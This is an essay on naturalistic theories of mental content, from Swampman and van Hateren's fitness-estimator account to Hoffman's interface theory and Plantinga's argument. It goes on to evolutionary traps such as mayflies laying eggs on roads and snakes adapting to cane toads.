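
In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, goes home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing unusual. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

If content is information, Swampman's states have content as soon as they depend on his surroundings. He also has content on Fodor's theory, because there content depends only on what would cause his thoughts now. On Millikan's and Neander's theories he has none, because no part of him has a history of selection. On Dretske's later theory he would have to learn first. Shea's theory implies that his states acquire content once they have helped him to learn or survive. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also defends a middle position, in which Swampman's states acquire content, but only through structures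 that persist for the right kind of reason.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs and argue that our intuitions are mistaken. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water is impossible, because water is H₂O. In the same way, if content depends on history, a Swampman with beliefs only seems possible. Papineau instead defends teleosemantics as a theory of what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary creature can't refute it. Schulte objects that if Swampman could have beliefs, even in principle, the theory hasn't explained what having a belief consists in.

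On van Hateren's account, Swampman has the same X as Davidson and, in the same surroundings, the same F, so his states have the same content from the first moment. Van Hateren argues that physical processes depend only on the present state of things, so a function that makes a causal difference must be the same in two identical organisms. The teleosemanticist can reply that biology has many legitimate categories that depend on history. For example, a chance duplicate of someone's daughter would behave exactly like her but would not be that person's offspring. But we usually expect beliefs to explain what people do, and being someone's offspring doesn't explain how a person moves.

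Other theories that don't depend on an organism's history can also cover Swampman, so he is not evidence for X in particular. Bence Nanay, for example, bases a trait's function on what would contribute to the organism's fitness now.

The case also affects van Hateren's own argument, whose last step is to infer that x is about f because selection maintains the match between them. Selection has never acted on Swampman's x, so selection can't be what makes it about anything. The argument has to rely instead on how x works now and what it would go on to do. A lucky match shouldn't be enough, since a random rhythm in some creature might match its fitness for an hour. Swampman's x is different because it comes from working senses and would keep following his fitness if conditions changed.

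### What leaving out the past costs

Van Hateren considers a polar bear in a tropical zoo. Its fur now harms it by keeping in heat, but in X retained heat still raises x, so x is too high. The new surroundings have caused an error without changing the component's content. On this view, content changes only when X itself changes, for example through learning.

Teleosemantics implies much the same about the bear, and this seems right. But van Hateren has to reach that conclusion without relying on the Arctic conditions in which the bear's ancestors evolved. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories without history have two options, both with problems. These theories make content depend on what certain parts of the organism are disposed to do. If those dispositions depend on the animal's actual body and surroundings, an injury or captivity can remove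 the content. The alternative is to ask what the parts would do under standard conditions, just as we call a sugar cube soluble even when cling film keeps it dry. But the standard conditions for an eye or a brain seem to be a healthy body and the kind of environment that selection fitted it for, so the theory would depend on history after all.

Hundertmark directs this argument at Nanay, Timothy Schroeder and Mark Bauer, but it can also be applied to van Hateren. On van Hateren's account, x is about f because matching f allows x to raise later fitness. In a small, bare cage, no change in behaviour could help an animal, so the match brings no benefit. If only the actual surroundings count, x stops being about f once the animal is in the cage.

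Van Hateren could reply that in nearly any surroundings where random change can help, x would have to follow something close to f, whatever the animal's history. This seems a reasonable answer for x as a whole.

Van Hateren's rule doesn't work so well for components of the fitness estimate. If we moved a vole to an island that has no foxes but does have a harmless animal with a similar scent, its danger component would still respond, and we would naturally say that the vole mistakes the animal for a fox. If a chance duplicate of the vole appeared there instead, then under the rule it would have the same fear of foxes, though no fox has affected it or its ancestors and none ever will. The duplicate's danger component would be useful in a place with foxes, but also in one where the animals with the similar scent carried a deadly disease. To say which place determines the component's content,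 we need to know what the component is for, and the duplicate has no past from which we could learn this.

### Sterile animals

A neutered cat that runs from a dog is surely afraid of the dog, but it is less clear how van Hateren's account explains this. Say a fertile cat has a 90% chance of surviving to breed when no dog is near and a 60% chance when one is. If it averages three surviving kittens when it breeds, the dog lowers its expected offspring from 2.7 to 1.8. A neutered cat's expected offspring are zero with or without the dog. If fitness is an expected rate of reproduction, the dog no longer affects it, and the cat's fear is about a factor that no longer exists. The cat's estimate of its own fitness, x, would also be far too high whenever the cat felt well.

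Inclusive fitness solves part of the problem. A sterile worker bee helps to raise close relatives, so food and danger still affect how many of its genes reach the next generation. But a neutered cat living alone helps no relatives. We could count survival as fitness even where reproduction is impossible, but then neutering the cat would change x from being about survival and reproduction to being about survival alone, even though X stayed the same.

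Van Hateren says briefly that mules have a normal X (the internal estimate of fitness) and therefore the usual functions. That is plausible, but a mule's X is normal because it resembles the X of horses and donkeys, which helped them to reproduce. Teleosemantics can explain the mule and the neutered cat directly. Fear of dogs helped the cat's ancestors to survive and breed, and neutering the cat doesn't change that.

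### History as the standard for error

Teleosemanticists can generalise this reply. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function, because selection preserved earlier pineal glands for doing so. The damaged gland's current abilities alone would not show that anything is wrong. In the same way, history provides a standard for a signal even when the animal is injured, caged or far from home. It also covers some states with no history of their own, because Millikan allows a new state to take its function from the mechanism that produced it. The vole's fear of humming could then be a mistake about danger, because the vole learned it through a process that selection favoured for finding real threats.

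Van Hateren's standard is the organism's present fitness, f, so its estimate x is wrong when it differs from f. But a mismatch is not always an error. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high perfectly measures the temperature plus three, and we call it wrong only because its purpose is to measure temperature. Likewise, an x that leaves out disease may accurately estimate fitness apart from disease. Van Hateren can answer that the organism would usually benefit more if x followed f itself. Both theories then base the standard for error on benefit, but van Hateren uses the benefit a match can be expected to bring, while teleosemantics uses the benefit it brought to ancestors.

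Van Hateren accepts that past fitness shaped X and that we need the past to explain how X acquired its structure. Without past selection or learning, a good estimate would be an extraordinary coincidence, as it is in Swampman. But on this view, history explains why the estimate is good, not what it is about. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, an online essay, similarly holds that states typically acquire content through selection but that the content consists in their present role. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, considers whether teleosemantics wrongly uses evolutionary history to explain how organisms work now, and argues that any such theory must meet one requirement about present properties and another about history.

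The cases of the vole and the cat suggest that van Hateren gives history too small a role. In a combined account, present fitness could determine how accurate x is, while past selection and learning determine what each component is about. Swampman's x would then follow his own prospects from the start, but his thoughts about foxes or friends would gain content only as experience corrected his X, much as Shea's theory implies. The neutered cat's fear would be about dogs, and the island vole's would be about foxes. Van Hateren would have to give up the claim that the past is irrelevant to what a state is about now, but he could keep the estimator and the feedback on random change.

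## Whether selection for fitness yields a true picture of the environment

Van Hateren argues that x, the organism's estimate of its own fitness, must match its real fitness, f, and that the components of the estimator, X, must match things in the environment, such as food, water and danger. The first claim could be true without the second. Suppose that pools with too little water and pools with too much are equally bad for an animal. If the animal perceived both only as "bad", it would judge its prospects correctly but know very little about the pools.

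The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks perception in general is like this. He compares it to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps us open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. According to his *interface theory*, natural selection has given us perceptions that guide useful action, and even space, time and physical objects are part of the interface, not the reality behind it.

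### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues support the theory with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They imagine animals that choose between territories. The state of a territory determines how much fitness an animal gains there, but the animal must choose using only a percept, which several states can produce.

Two competing strategies use the same percepts and the same information about how common each state is, how likely it is to produce each percept and how much fitness it brings. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state behind each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state brings the most fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that could have produced a percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

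Their example has three foods and two percepts, which we can think of as a sweet smell and a sour one.

| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A sweet item is most likely B, and a sour one is most likely C. The truth strategy therefore chooses sweet items, which have an average fitness value of 5. The fitness-only strategy chooses sour items, which average 6.6 because one in five is the very nourishing A.

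The main step of the proof is that the fitness-only strategy always chooses the percept with the highest average payoff, so no other choice can do better on average. It then drives the truth strategy to extinction, except perhaps when both favour the same territory. A 2017 draft of the paper estimates the chance that they favour different territories as at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible percepts and the payoffs and probabilities vary at random. This minimum is 78% for ten percepts and approaches 100% as n grows.

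The estimate looks doubtful. The draft divides the n ways of choosing the same percept by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of choosing two different ones, and treats the result as a probability. The two strategies' choices are also related, because a percept whose most probable state has high fitness tends to have high average fitness too. If each percept came from only one state, the strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. These problems don't affect the main step of the proof.

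But that step shows less than the theorem's name suggests. An organism using the truth strategy acts only on the most probable state of the world, like someone who never insures their house because it probably won't burn down. The fitness-only strategy does better because it also takes less probable states into account, which requires correct probabilities for those states. The theorem therefore compares two ways of using percepts, and the better one relies on at least as much truth about the world as the other.

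Jonathan Cohen made a related objection to Hoffman's simulations on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). He argued that they show only that a strategy that represents payoffs accurately beats one that represents resources accurately. Hoffman replied in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019) that percepts need not be accurate even about fitness, since an animal only has to gain more fitness than its competitors.

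The disagreement between Cohen and Hoffman threatens the components, but not the claim that x must match f. If Cohen is right, Hoffman's results support that claim. If Hoffman is right, the match may be rough, but van Hateren's selection argument supported only a rough match anyway.

### Pools of water

In Hoffman's simulations, unlike in the theorem, animals differ in what they perceive. Mark et al. (2010) argue that an interface needs less information than an accurate picture, which saves time and energy. The interface can also have an advantage when both use the same number of percepts.

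Suppose that pools hold from 0 to 10 units of water, that all amounts are equally common, and that an animal can perceive only two kinds of pool. A pool with 5 units is best and adds 5 points to the animal's fitness. Each unit above or below 5 reduces that gain by one point. If the animal groups pools by fitness gain, with 3 to 7 units as one percept and all other amounts as the other, the first group adds 3.8 points on average and the second adds 1. If it groups them by amount, with 0 to 4 units as "low" and 5 to 10 as "high", low pools add 2 points on average and high pools add 2.5, so these percepts hardly help it choose.

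Now suppose a dry season begins and the animal needs as much water as it can get, so each pool's payoff is half its amount. "The rest" now includes both the best pools and the worst. Its average payoff is 2.5, the same as for the middling pools, so an animal that relies on this grouping does no better than choosing at random. Grouping by amount works much better, because the average payoff is 3.75 for high pools and 1 for low pools.

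The table gives the average payoff when the animal chooses between two random pools and knows what it currently needs.

| What the animal needs | Grouping by payoff | Grouping by amount |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 units | 2.97 | 2.40 |
| As much as possible | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| As little as possible | 2.50 | 3.18 |

If the animal always needs about 5 units, grouping by payoff wins. If it sometimes needs about 5 units and otherwise needs as much as possible, grouping by amount wins when the second need occurs more than about 46% of the time.

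An animal that could perceive all eleven amounts would do at least as well as either of these, whatever it needed. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examined every way of grouping four equally likely states. If the task is to tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, a grouping that makes only this distinction carries one bit of information and always gives the right answer. A grouping that merges 1 with 3 but keeps 2 and 4 separate carries 1.5 bits and gives the right answer only 75% of the time. So a grouping that carries less information can score higher if it keeps the distinction the task requires. But splitting a group further never lowered the best possible score. It raised the score in 90 of 135 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other 45.

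### When one sense serves many needs

Several of Hoffman's critics argue that real animals are like the one whose needs change. *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) summarises an early version of this objection, which the vision scientist Barton Anderson raised in 2015. An animal that perceives only that its salt level is wrong doesn't know whether to seek salt or avoid it. To correct this within its lifetime, it has to perceive the amount of salt, even though the best amount lies in the middle.

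In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez accepts Hoffman's result for animals that act on a single cue. In one version of Hoffman's model, with four percepts and a payoff that peaks at 1 in the middle of the range, the best grouping by payoff averages 0.67, while the best grouping that preserves order averages 0.48. But animals usually combine several cues. In our example, an animal's eyes can register how much water a pool holds but not how thirsty the animal is, so its visual system alone can't sort pools by payoff. It does best to pass on the amount, which some later process can combine with thirst. Martínez supports this with a model based on a choice that bark beetles face. The animal has two possible responses, each best in a different context, and the most useful signals carry a lot of information about the cue itself.

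Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, also conclude from a model that organisms with at least partly accurate visual representations would generally be more successful than those without them, even when both use the same number of bits.

The most detailed simulations come from Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Their animals had two percepts for eleven amounts of a resource. An animal always knew how much reward each amount would bring in its current task, but it could not change its percepts to suit the task. Populations of 1,000 animals evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks. They counted the percepts as veridical if one covered the lower amounts and the other covered the higher amounts.

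| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which a veridical grouping became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Animals in these simulations benefited from perceiving order because payoffs followed smooth curves, so similar amounts had similar effects, as they often do in nature. If each task had assigned payoffs to the amounts at random, no division into five and six amounts would have been better on average than any other. The same point weakens another of Hoffman's arguments. According to Dalla Riva, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020) proves that the payoffs of a single task almost never preserve structures such as order when there are many states. If we assigned eleven different payoffs to eleven amounts at random, they would rise or fall steadily with the amount only about once in 20 million tries, but the effects of water on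 an animal are not random in this way.

The simulations also assume that an animal's goals don't change what it perceives. Some visual illusions support this, since two equal lines can still look unequal after we have measured them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how much goals affect perception.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had already answered similar objections in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*. They see no reason why an interface should adapt to changing payoffs more slowly than accurate perception does. For animals with many tasks, they suggest that evolution groups similar tasks and provides one representation for each group. They argue that these representations are broadly useful because they suit many payoffs, not because they are true.

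The answer about changing payoffs is incomplete. An animal that regroups pools by payoff when it becomes thirsty needs an internal state that still distinguishes 2 units from 8. If its senses have already merged the two amounts, no later process can separate them.

Dalla Riva's theorem addresses the argument about many tasks. It defines a distance between any two states of the world, w₁ and w₂:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average of (v(w₁) − v(w₂))² over all the animal's tasks

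Here v is what a state is worth in a given task. Pools with 2 and 8 units of water are each worth 2 to an animal that needs about 5 units, so if that is its only need, the distance between them is zero. If the animal needs as much water as possible half the time, the pools are worth 1 and 4 at those times, and the distance is half of (4 − 1)², or 4.5. Dalla Riva proves that the best set of percepts merges only states whose distance is zero, provided the animal has enough percepts. Adding tasks can create new distinctions that matter but never removes old ones. Under certain conditions on mutation, selection moves a population towards the best set of percepts. Selection can still favour an interface if there is only one task.

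The theorem concerns which states an animal distinguishes, and it would still hold if we swapped the percepts' labels. Hoffman could therefore accept it and still maintain that the world is nothing like our percepts. But one thing can be about another without resembling it, as the word "water" is about water. Van Hateren needs only a component that rises and falls with the amount of water.

### Whether the estimator benefits from truth

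Van Hateren holds that truth is useful to X, even though selection does not favour truth as such, because X has to work even in circumstances that have never occurred. A component that tracks the real amount of water should work in more of these circumstances than one that tracks how much each amount usually adds to fitness.

The water example supports this only when the animal's needs change. If an animal always needed 5 units, a component that grouped pools by payoff would be ideal for X. Anderson's objection would not apply, because x doesn't set the direction of change. A component that represents the amount of water helps X only when the amount's effect on fitness also depends on something else, such as heat or thirst.

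This must be common, since most causes of fitness affect one another. Vision is probably the clearest case, because an animal can use the same view of a slope to find food, hide or escape. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) also concludes that vision requires true internal models. A component that registers only smells that are always bad for the animal has less need to distinguish their sources.

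Still, the contrast between X and selection is less sharp than van Hateren suggests, because selection also shaped X. Selection can only favour the kind of component that coped well when earlier generations met something new, since it can't favour one for being right in conditions that have not yet arisen. We should therefore expect components to follow real factors most closely in lineages whose needs and surroundings have often changed. Even in those lineages, X may miss a distinction that seldom affected the ancestors' fitness. For example, carbon monoxide from a faulty heater can kill people because they can neither see nor smell it.

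### Errors that pay

The percepts in the water example are coarse but not mistaken. In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which explains why selection might favour mistakes. An animal can benefit from making more errors overall if it makes fewer harmful ones, as with the beavers that dive at every splash.

Suppose that 100 voles each hear a rustle, and that foxes cause five of the rustles. Running away lowers a vole's expected number of offspring by 0.02, and staying near a fox lowers it by 1. If all the voles run, 95 of them run when there is no fox, and the group loses 2 expected offspring. If they all stay, only five make a mistake, but the group loses 5 expected offspring.

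The voles don't have to believe anything false to get this benefit. A vole that correctly puts the chance of a fox at 5% should still run, because running is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%. Exaggerating the danger helps only if something prevents the vole from acting on small chances, for example if it runs only when a fox seems more likely than not. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash also cite a standard example of error management in people, that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. But a man could also act on a small chance of success without overestimating it.

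Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett used this distinction in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) to look for false beliefs that were useful in themselves, excluding cautious habits and by-products of useful mental systems. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions met their criteria. These are mildly inflated views of our own abilities and prospects, which might help someone persist with a difficult task or recover from an illness. Psychologists disagree about how large these benefits are.

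Unequal harms can also make accuracy more valuable. Dalla Riva points out that when some errors are catastrophic, failing to distinguish the states that lead to them does more harm. A vole that could tell a fox's rustle from the wind's would avoid both attacks and needless running.

### Whether a biased fitness estimate could do better

An animal may also be unsure whether its way of living still works. Suppose that giving up a good way of living loses it 0.9 expected offspring, because good ones are hard to find again, while staying with a bad one loses it 0.3. It should then change only if there is more than a 75% chance that its present way has failed. An accurate x can produce this behaviour if the animal responds to it cautiously enough, and an optimistic x can produce it with a less cautious response. As we saw, selection can't set the scale of x when the response can evolve too, so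 an optimistic x can do as well as an accurate one, but it could do better only if the response couldn't adjust or x had some other use.

Social life might provide such a use. If rivals back down when an animal seems confident, an x that is too high could win it contests. The benefit would have to outweigh the harm of changing too little when the animal was in trouble. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a model in which agents evolve to misperceive the payoffs of a game with their neighbours, and as a result cooperate in less competitive environments. This bias evolves even though an agent that suddenly perceived the payoffs correctly could exploit its neighbours and raise its own fitness in the short term. But the agents misperceive the payoffs of particular actions, not their fitness as a whole.

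Some bias can make x more accurate. Suppose fitness varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and X's reading of it has a random error of the same typical size. If x equals the reading, its typical error is 0.2. If x is halfway between the reading and 1, its typical error falls to about 0.14, but struggling organisms then tend to overestimate their fitness and thriving ones to underestimate it. So even if animals systematically misjudge their prospects, selection may still favour accuracy.

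### Plantinga's argument

Hoffman's theory seems to undermine itself, because it relies on evolutionary theory, which biologists developed by observing organisms. Hoffman replies in *There will never be a theory of everything* that scientific theories are provisional models that lead to the deeper theories that replace them. This is a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but it also means we can't be more confident in Hoffman's conclusion than in the evolutionary theory behind it.

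The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses a similar difficulty to argue against naturalism, meaning the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever beliefs go with it. Plantinga therefore argues that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to judge. Anyone who accepts both then has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including these two. Plantinga does not reject evolution itself, since God could have guided it to produce reliable minds.

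To show that false beliefs can lead to useful behaviour, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man named Paul who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul survives as well as someone who fears tigers. Plantinga also asks how likely we are to be reliable if each belief has an even chance of being true. With 100 independent beliefs, the chance that at least 75 are true is about one in 3.5 million.

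Many of our beliefs come from the same faculties, so they are not independent in this way. If our eyes mislead us about one slope, they will probably mislead us about others. If Paul thought that running away was the way to pet an animal, he would also run from a tame dog that he wanted to pet. A single belief has to work with many desires, much as one set of percepts had to serve many tasks in Berke and colleagues' simulations. A true belief will usually work with more desires than a false one.

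The estimator account adds that the content of a perceptual state can't vary freely while its role stays the same. Paul's tiger component lowers x, and x would match f less well if the component responded to friendly animals. On van Hateren's account, the component is therefore about something dangerous, whatever Paul might say about it. This makes widespread error in perception much less likely than Plantinga suggests, at least for things that affected our ancestors' fitness in varied ways. But teleosemantics offers a similar answer, so this is not evidence for X.

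Plantinga would object that once we have reason to doubt our minds, we can't use science to defend them. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to prove, without any assumptions, that our minds are reliable. But Plantinga himself uses biology to support his premise that evolution makes reliability improbable or impossible to judge, so a critic can use the same biology to challenge it.

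The account gives much less reason to think that abstract beliefs are true. A false belief about the origin of the universe or the nature of infinity would not have made an ancestor's estimate of its own fitness (x) less accurate. The philosopher Paul Griffiths made a similar distinction in a talk described in Evolving Thoughts' *Travel Diary 11* (2009), arguing that evolutionary debunking works against religion and morality but fails where evolution tracks fitness by tracking truth.

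Van Hateren's extensive fitness makes the problem worse, because it includes the success of people who think and behave alike. A shared myth could help a group stay together and so raise its members' extensive fitness. X might then accurately reflect the benefit to them of believing the myth, even though the myth was false.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that our perceptual systems may be "true enough", since they have enabled us to measure the speed of light and sequence our genome. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that successful prediction implies nothing about the objective world except that it must have at least a certain number of states. They are right if "implies" means "logically guarantees". But evidence can make a theory more probable without guaranteeing it, as most scientific evidence does.

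Perception can lend some support to abstract beliefs. A physicist who tests a theory about atoms still has to read a dial, and the estimator account gives some reason to trust our eyes for that. If many independent measurements agree with the theory, its support comes from those measurements, not from any benefit the belief brought our ancestors. A belief that makes no difference to anything we could observe gets no such support.

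## How the connection can fail and what restores it

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to something useful now leads them to harm, even though better options are available. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) attributes traps to human activity, which separates cues from their consequences for fitness. Field studies of traps show what can happen to any inner signal when the world changes faster than selection can adjust the signal, although they are not about X, the conjectured process that estimates an organism's own fitness.

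Ecology has cases like the philosophers' frog that snaps at pellets. *Aquatic ecologist wants to free species from evolutionary traps* (2013) describes a frog that mistook a Christmas light for a glowing insect, and male jewel beetles in Australia that try to mate with beer bottles because the shiny brown glass looks like a female. The article also reports that traps work better the more closely they resemble the cue the animal evolved to respond to.

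### Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads

Adult mayflies lay their eggs on water and have very little time to do it. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species mating above a dry road near a mountain creek outside Budapest and laying their eggs on it. Each female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of the eggs on the road survive.

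To find out what attracted the insects, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted landings on a 10-centimetre-square patch of each for 30 seconds at a time. In fourteen counts on one evening, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The black patch had 166 landings in its busiest half-minute. In a similar test with another species, the sheets were all equally warm, so heat could not explain the preference.

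Kriska and colleagues conclude that mayflies recognise water by the polarized light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Smooth, dark asphalt reflects light in the same way. The insects' eyes were therefore working normally, but more things in their environment now reflected such light.

A bridge can give mayflies two false cues at once, lamplight and polarized reflections from the asphalt. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes a bridge over the Danube where millions of mayflies swarmed over about two weeks. Females fly upstream before laying, offsetting the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. The lamps drew them up from the river, and the asphalt below polarized the lamplight it reflected. About 99% of the dead insects on the bridge were female. When the researchers placed lights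 above the river, horizontally polarized light attracted on average five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarized light.

Traps can also arise without an artificial object. Lake sturgeon use water temperature and the lunar cycle to time their spawning, but climate change makes these cues less reliable. Experiments in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* link the resulting conditions to lower survival of the larvae. In *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were already there. The adults' presence can be an outdated signal that misleads young fish that might have chosen better alone.

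### Errors that raise x

If the mayfly's water signal feeds into X, then x, her estimate of her own fitness, is high while she lays her eggs on the road, where they have no chance of surviving. The estimate-driven loop would have trouble correcting this error, because random change slows down when x is too high. An organism whose x is too low keeps changing, so it will probably soon leave its situation or alter the faulty part of X.

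The stranded organism in van Hateren's 2015 model, 10 units away from the best type, does far better with an accurate x. Its hereditary steps then have a typical size of 10.4, and about 26% of its offspring reach the good zone. If its x were instead 1.82, the correct value for a perfectly matched organism, the model's formula would shrink the typical step to about 1.9, and only about 0.8% of its offspring would reach it. That is slightly worse than the 1.2% with a constant step size of 2 and no estimator.

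The same reasoning applies to X, because X is part of the organism and can change during its life. A version of X that always produced a high x would slow the changes that might replace it. Within a single lifetime, the loop would therefore tend to preserve overoptimistic estimators. Either selection over many generations or learning that doesn't depend on x has to counteract this. Neither can help an individual mayfly, since she lays eggs once and soon dies.

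### Snakes, lizards and cane toads

In 1935 people released cane toads in Australia to control pests of sugar cane. The toads contain a heart poison that no native Australian frog or toad has. A toad must have seemed like food to a snake that lives mainly on frogs. Anecdotal reports describe massive declines in red-bellied black snakes after the toads arrived.

Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, compared black snakes from places with and without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its largest poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the twelve snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none of the twelve from areas where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years did. With so few snakes tested, about one in five snakes in the toad areas could still be willing to eat a toad.

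Selection is a likelier explanation for this than learning from experience. The researchers took 16 snakes from toad-free areas and gave each one a mouse or a lizard laced with enough poison to slow the snake's movements by more than half for over a day. Afterwards the snakes ate that kind of prey as readily as before. Repeated small doses didn't make snakes more resistant to the poison either. If selection is the cause, it must have worked within 23 snake generations. It may have favoured snakes that avoid toads from birth, or snakes that can learn from one bad meal, as the snakes from toad-free areas could not.

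The snakes' bodies changed too. A given dose of toad poison slowed snakes from toad areas less than it slowed other snakes, and resistance was higher where toads had been present longer. *Adapting to an invasive species* (Phillips and Shine, 2004) had already reported changes in body shape, including relatively smaller heads in black snakes from toad areas, which keep them from swallowing the largest and most poisonous toads.

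Avoiding toads repairs the link by bringing the snake's behaviour into line with the new danger. Resistance and a small head repair it without changing the old signal for food. They make the signal less wrong, because a toad that the snake can survive eating is closer to being food. People can also repair a link by removing the false cue. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, a matt black surface copied from rose petals attracted practically no mayflies, while smooth black plastic attracted many. If X exists, a good match between x and real fitness could likewise return without X improving.

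Not every predator recovered. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed two large lizards, the yellow-spotted monitor and the lace monitor, at 45 sites. Earlier studies had found that yellow-spotted monitors decline by more than 90% when toads arrive. At most sites, the researchers found no sign that they had recovered, even where toads had been present for up to 80 years. Yellow-spotted monitors can breed at one year old, so they had had more generations to adapt than the black snakes. The toads hardly affected the numbers of lace monitors.

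Yellow-spotted monitors have failed to recover even though they can learn to avoid toads. Conservationists have trained them to do so, and the training reduces the losses. In the wild, however, the first large toad may kill a lizard before it can learn. A lizard that correctly treats toads as dangerous also needs other food, and Pettit and colleagues suggest that a shortage of other prey makes things worse in the tropical north, where small mammals had already become scarce.

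### What decides whether a population recovers

The recovery of a signal is different from the recovery of a population. Suppose 10,000 animals meet a new trap, and ten of them have an inherited tendency to avoid it. The avoiders leave an average of 1.2 offspring each, and the others leave 0.1.

| Generation | Animals that enter the trap | Avoiders | Share of avoiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
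| 1 | 999 | 12 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 14 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| 38 | 0 | About 10,000 | 100% |

Selection restores the link by removing almost every animal that lacks it. After four generations nearly all the animals respond correctly, but only about 22 are left. The population takes another 34 generations to return to its original size. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* calls this kind of initial decline the demographic cost of selection.

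Population size matters because rare avoiders are easily lost. Even if avoiders average 1.2 offspring each, a single avoider has only about a 31% chance of founding a line that lasts, assuming offspring numbers vary at random. If one animal in a thousand is an avoider on average, a population of 10,000 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one such line, while a population of 500 has about a 15% chance.

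Recovery also depends on how much the animals differ in ways they can pass on. Half of the black snakes from toad-free areas already refused toads, so if that refusal is partly inherited, selection had plenty of variation to act on. Phillips (2004) found that resistance to toad poison in another snake, the keelback, was highly heritable and had no measurable trade-offs, such as slower movement. Phillips, Greenlees and colleagues argue in *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species*, based on work on death adders, that a species can adapt quickly if its members' traits strongly predict which of them the invader will harm.

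Learning can be much faster than selection, but the animal must survive its mistake and have time to use what it learned. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* argues that learning may be vital because selection often can't keep pace with changes caused by people. It also notes that some traps, like the road for the mayfly, give an animal only one chance to respond in its life.

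Black snakes may also be an unusually fortunate case. Hendry (2018) reports that definitive examples of wild populations recovering from decline by evolving are very rare, although there are many laboratory examples. Wild populations are harder to follow, so some recoveries may go unnoticed. Still, the evidence supports only a limited version of van Hateren's claim that selection removes bad estimates, because if the change is sudden enough, selection can remove the whole population along with them.

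### Drugs and contraception

*Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers usually call a trap a "mismatch" when the animal is a human. *The evolution of personality disorders* gives the example of the desire for fat and carbohydrates, which once led people to game and fruit and now leads them to fast food and pastries.

Addictive drugs act directly on brain systems that respond to food and sex, which are among the systems where van Hateren suggests looking for X. A drug could therefore raise x while the user's health and prospects got worse. High x should make the user's behaviour less variable, and addiction does narrow what people do. But ordinary learning from reward explains this just as well, because people tend to repeat what has been rewarding. Withdrawal fits the theory less well. A fall in x should make behaviour more variable in general, but a person in withdrawal often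 searches for the drug in particular.

These drugs may be new to animals more in their dose and purity than in their chemistry. Most of them are plant poisons or close chemical relatives of plant poisons, and land animals have lived alongside plants for about 400 million years. Nicotine, for example, protects tobacco plants from insects. The usual explanation, that the brain has no defence against such drugs because it evolved before they existed, is therefore incomplete.

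Contraception lowers a person's chance of having children without making sex less rewarding. According to Alvergne and Lummaa (2010), about 100 million women use the contraceptive pill, which changes menstrual hormones by mimicking pregnancy. Unlike the mayfly, a woman on the pill knows what it does and has usually chosen it for that reason.

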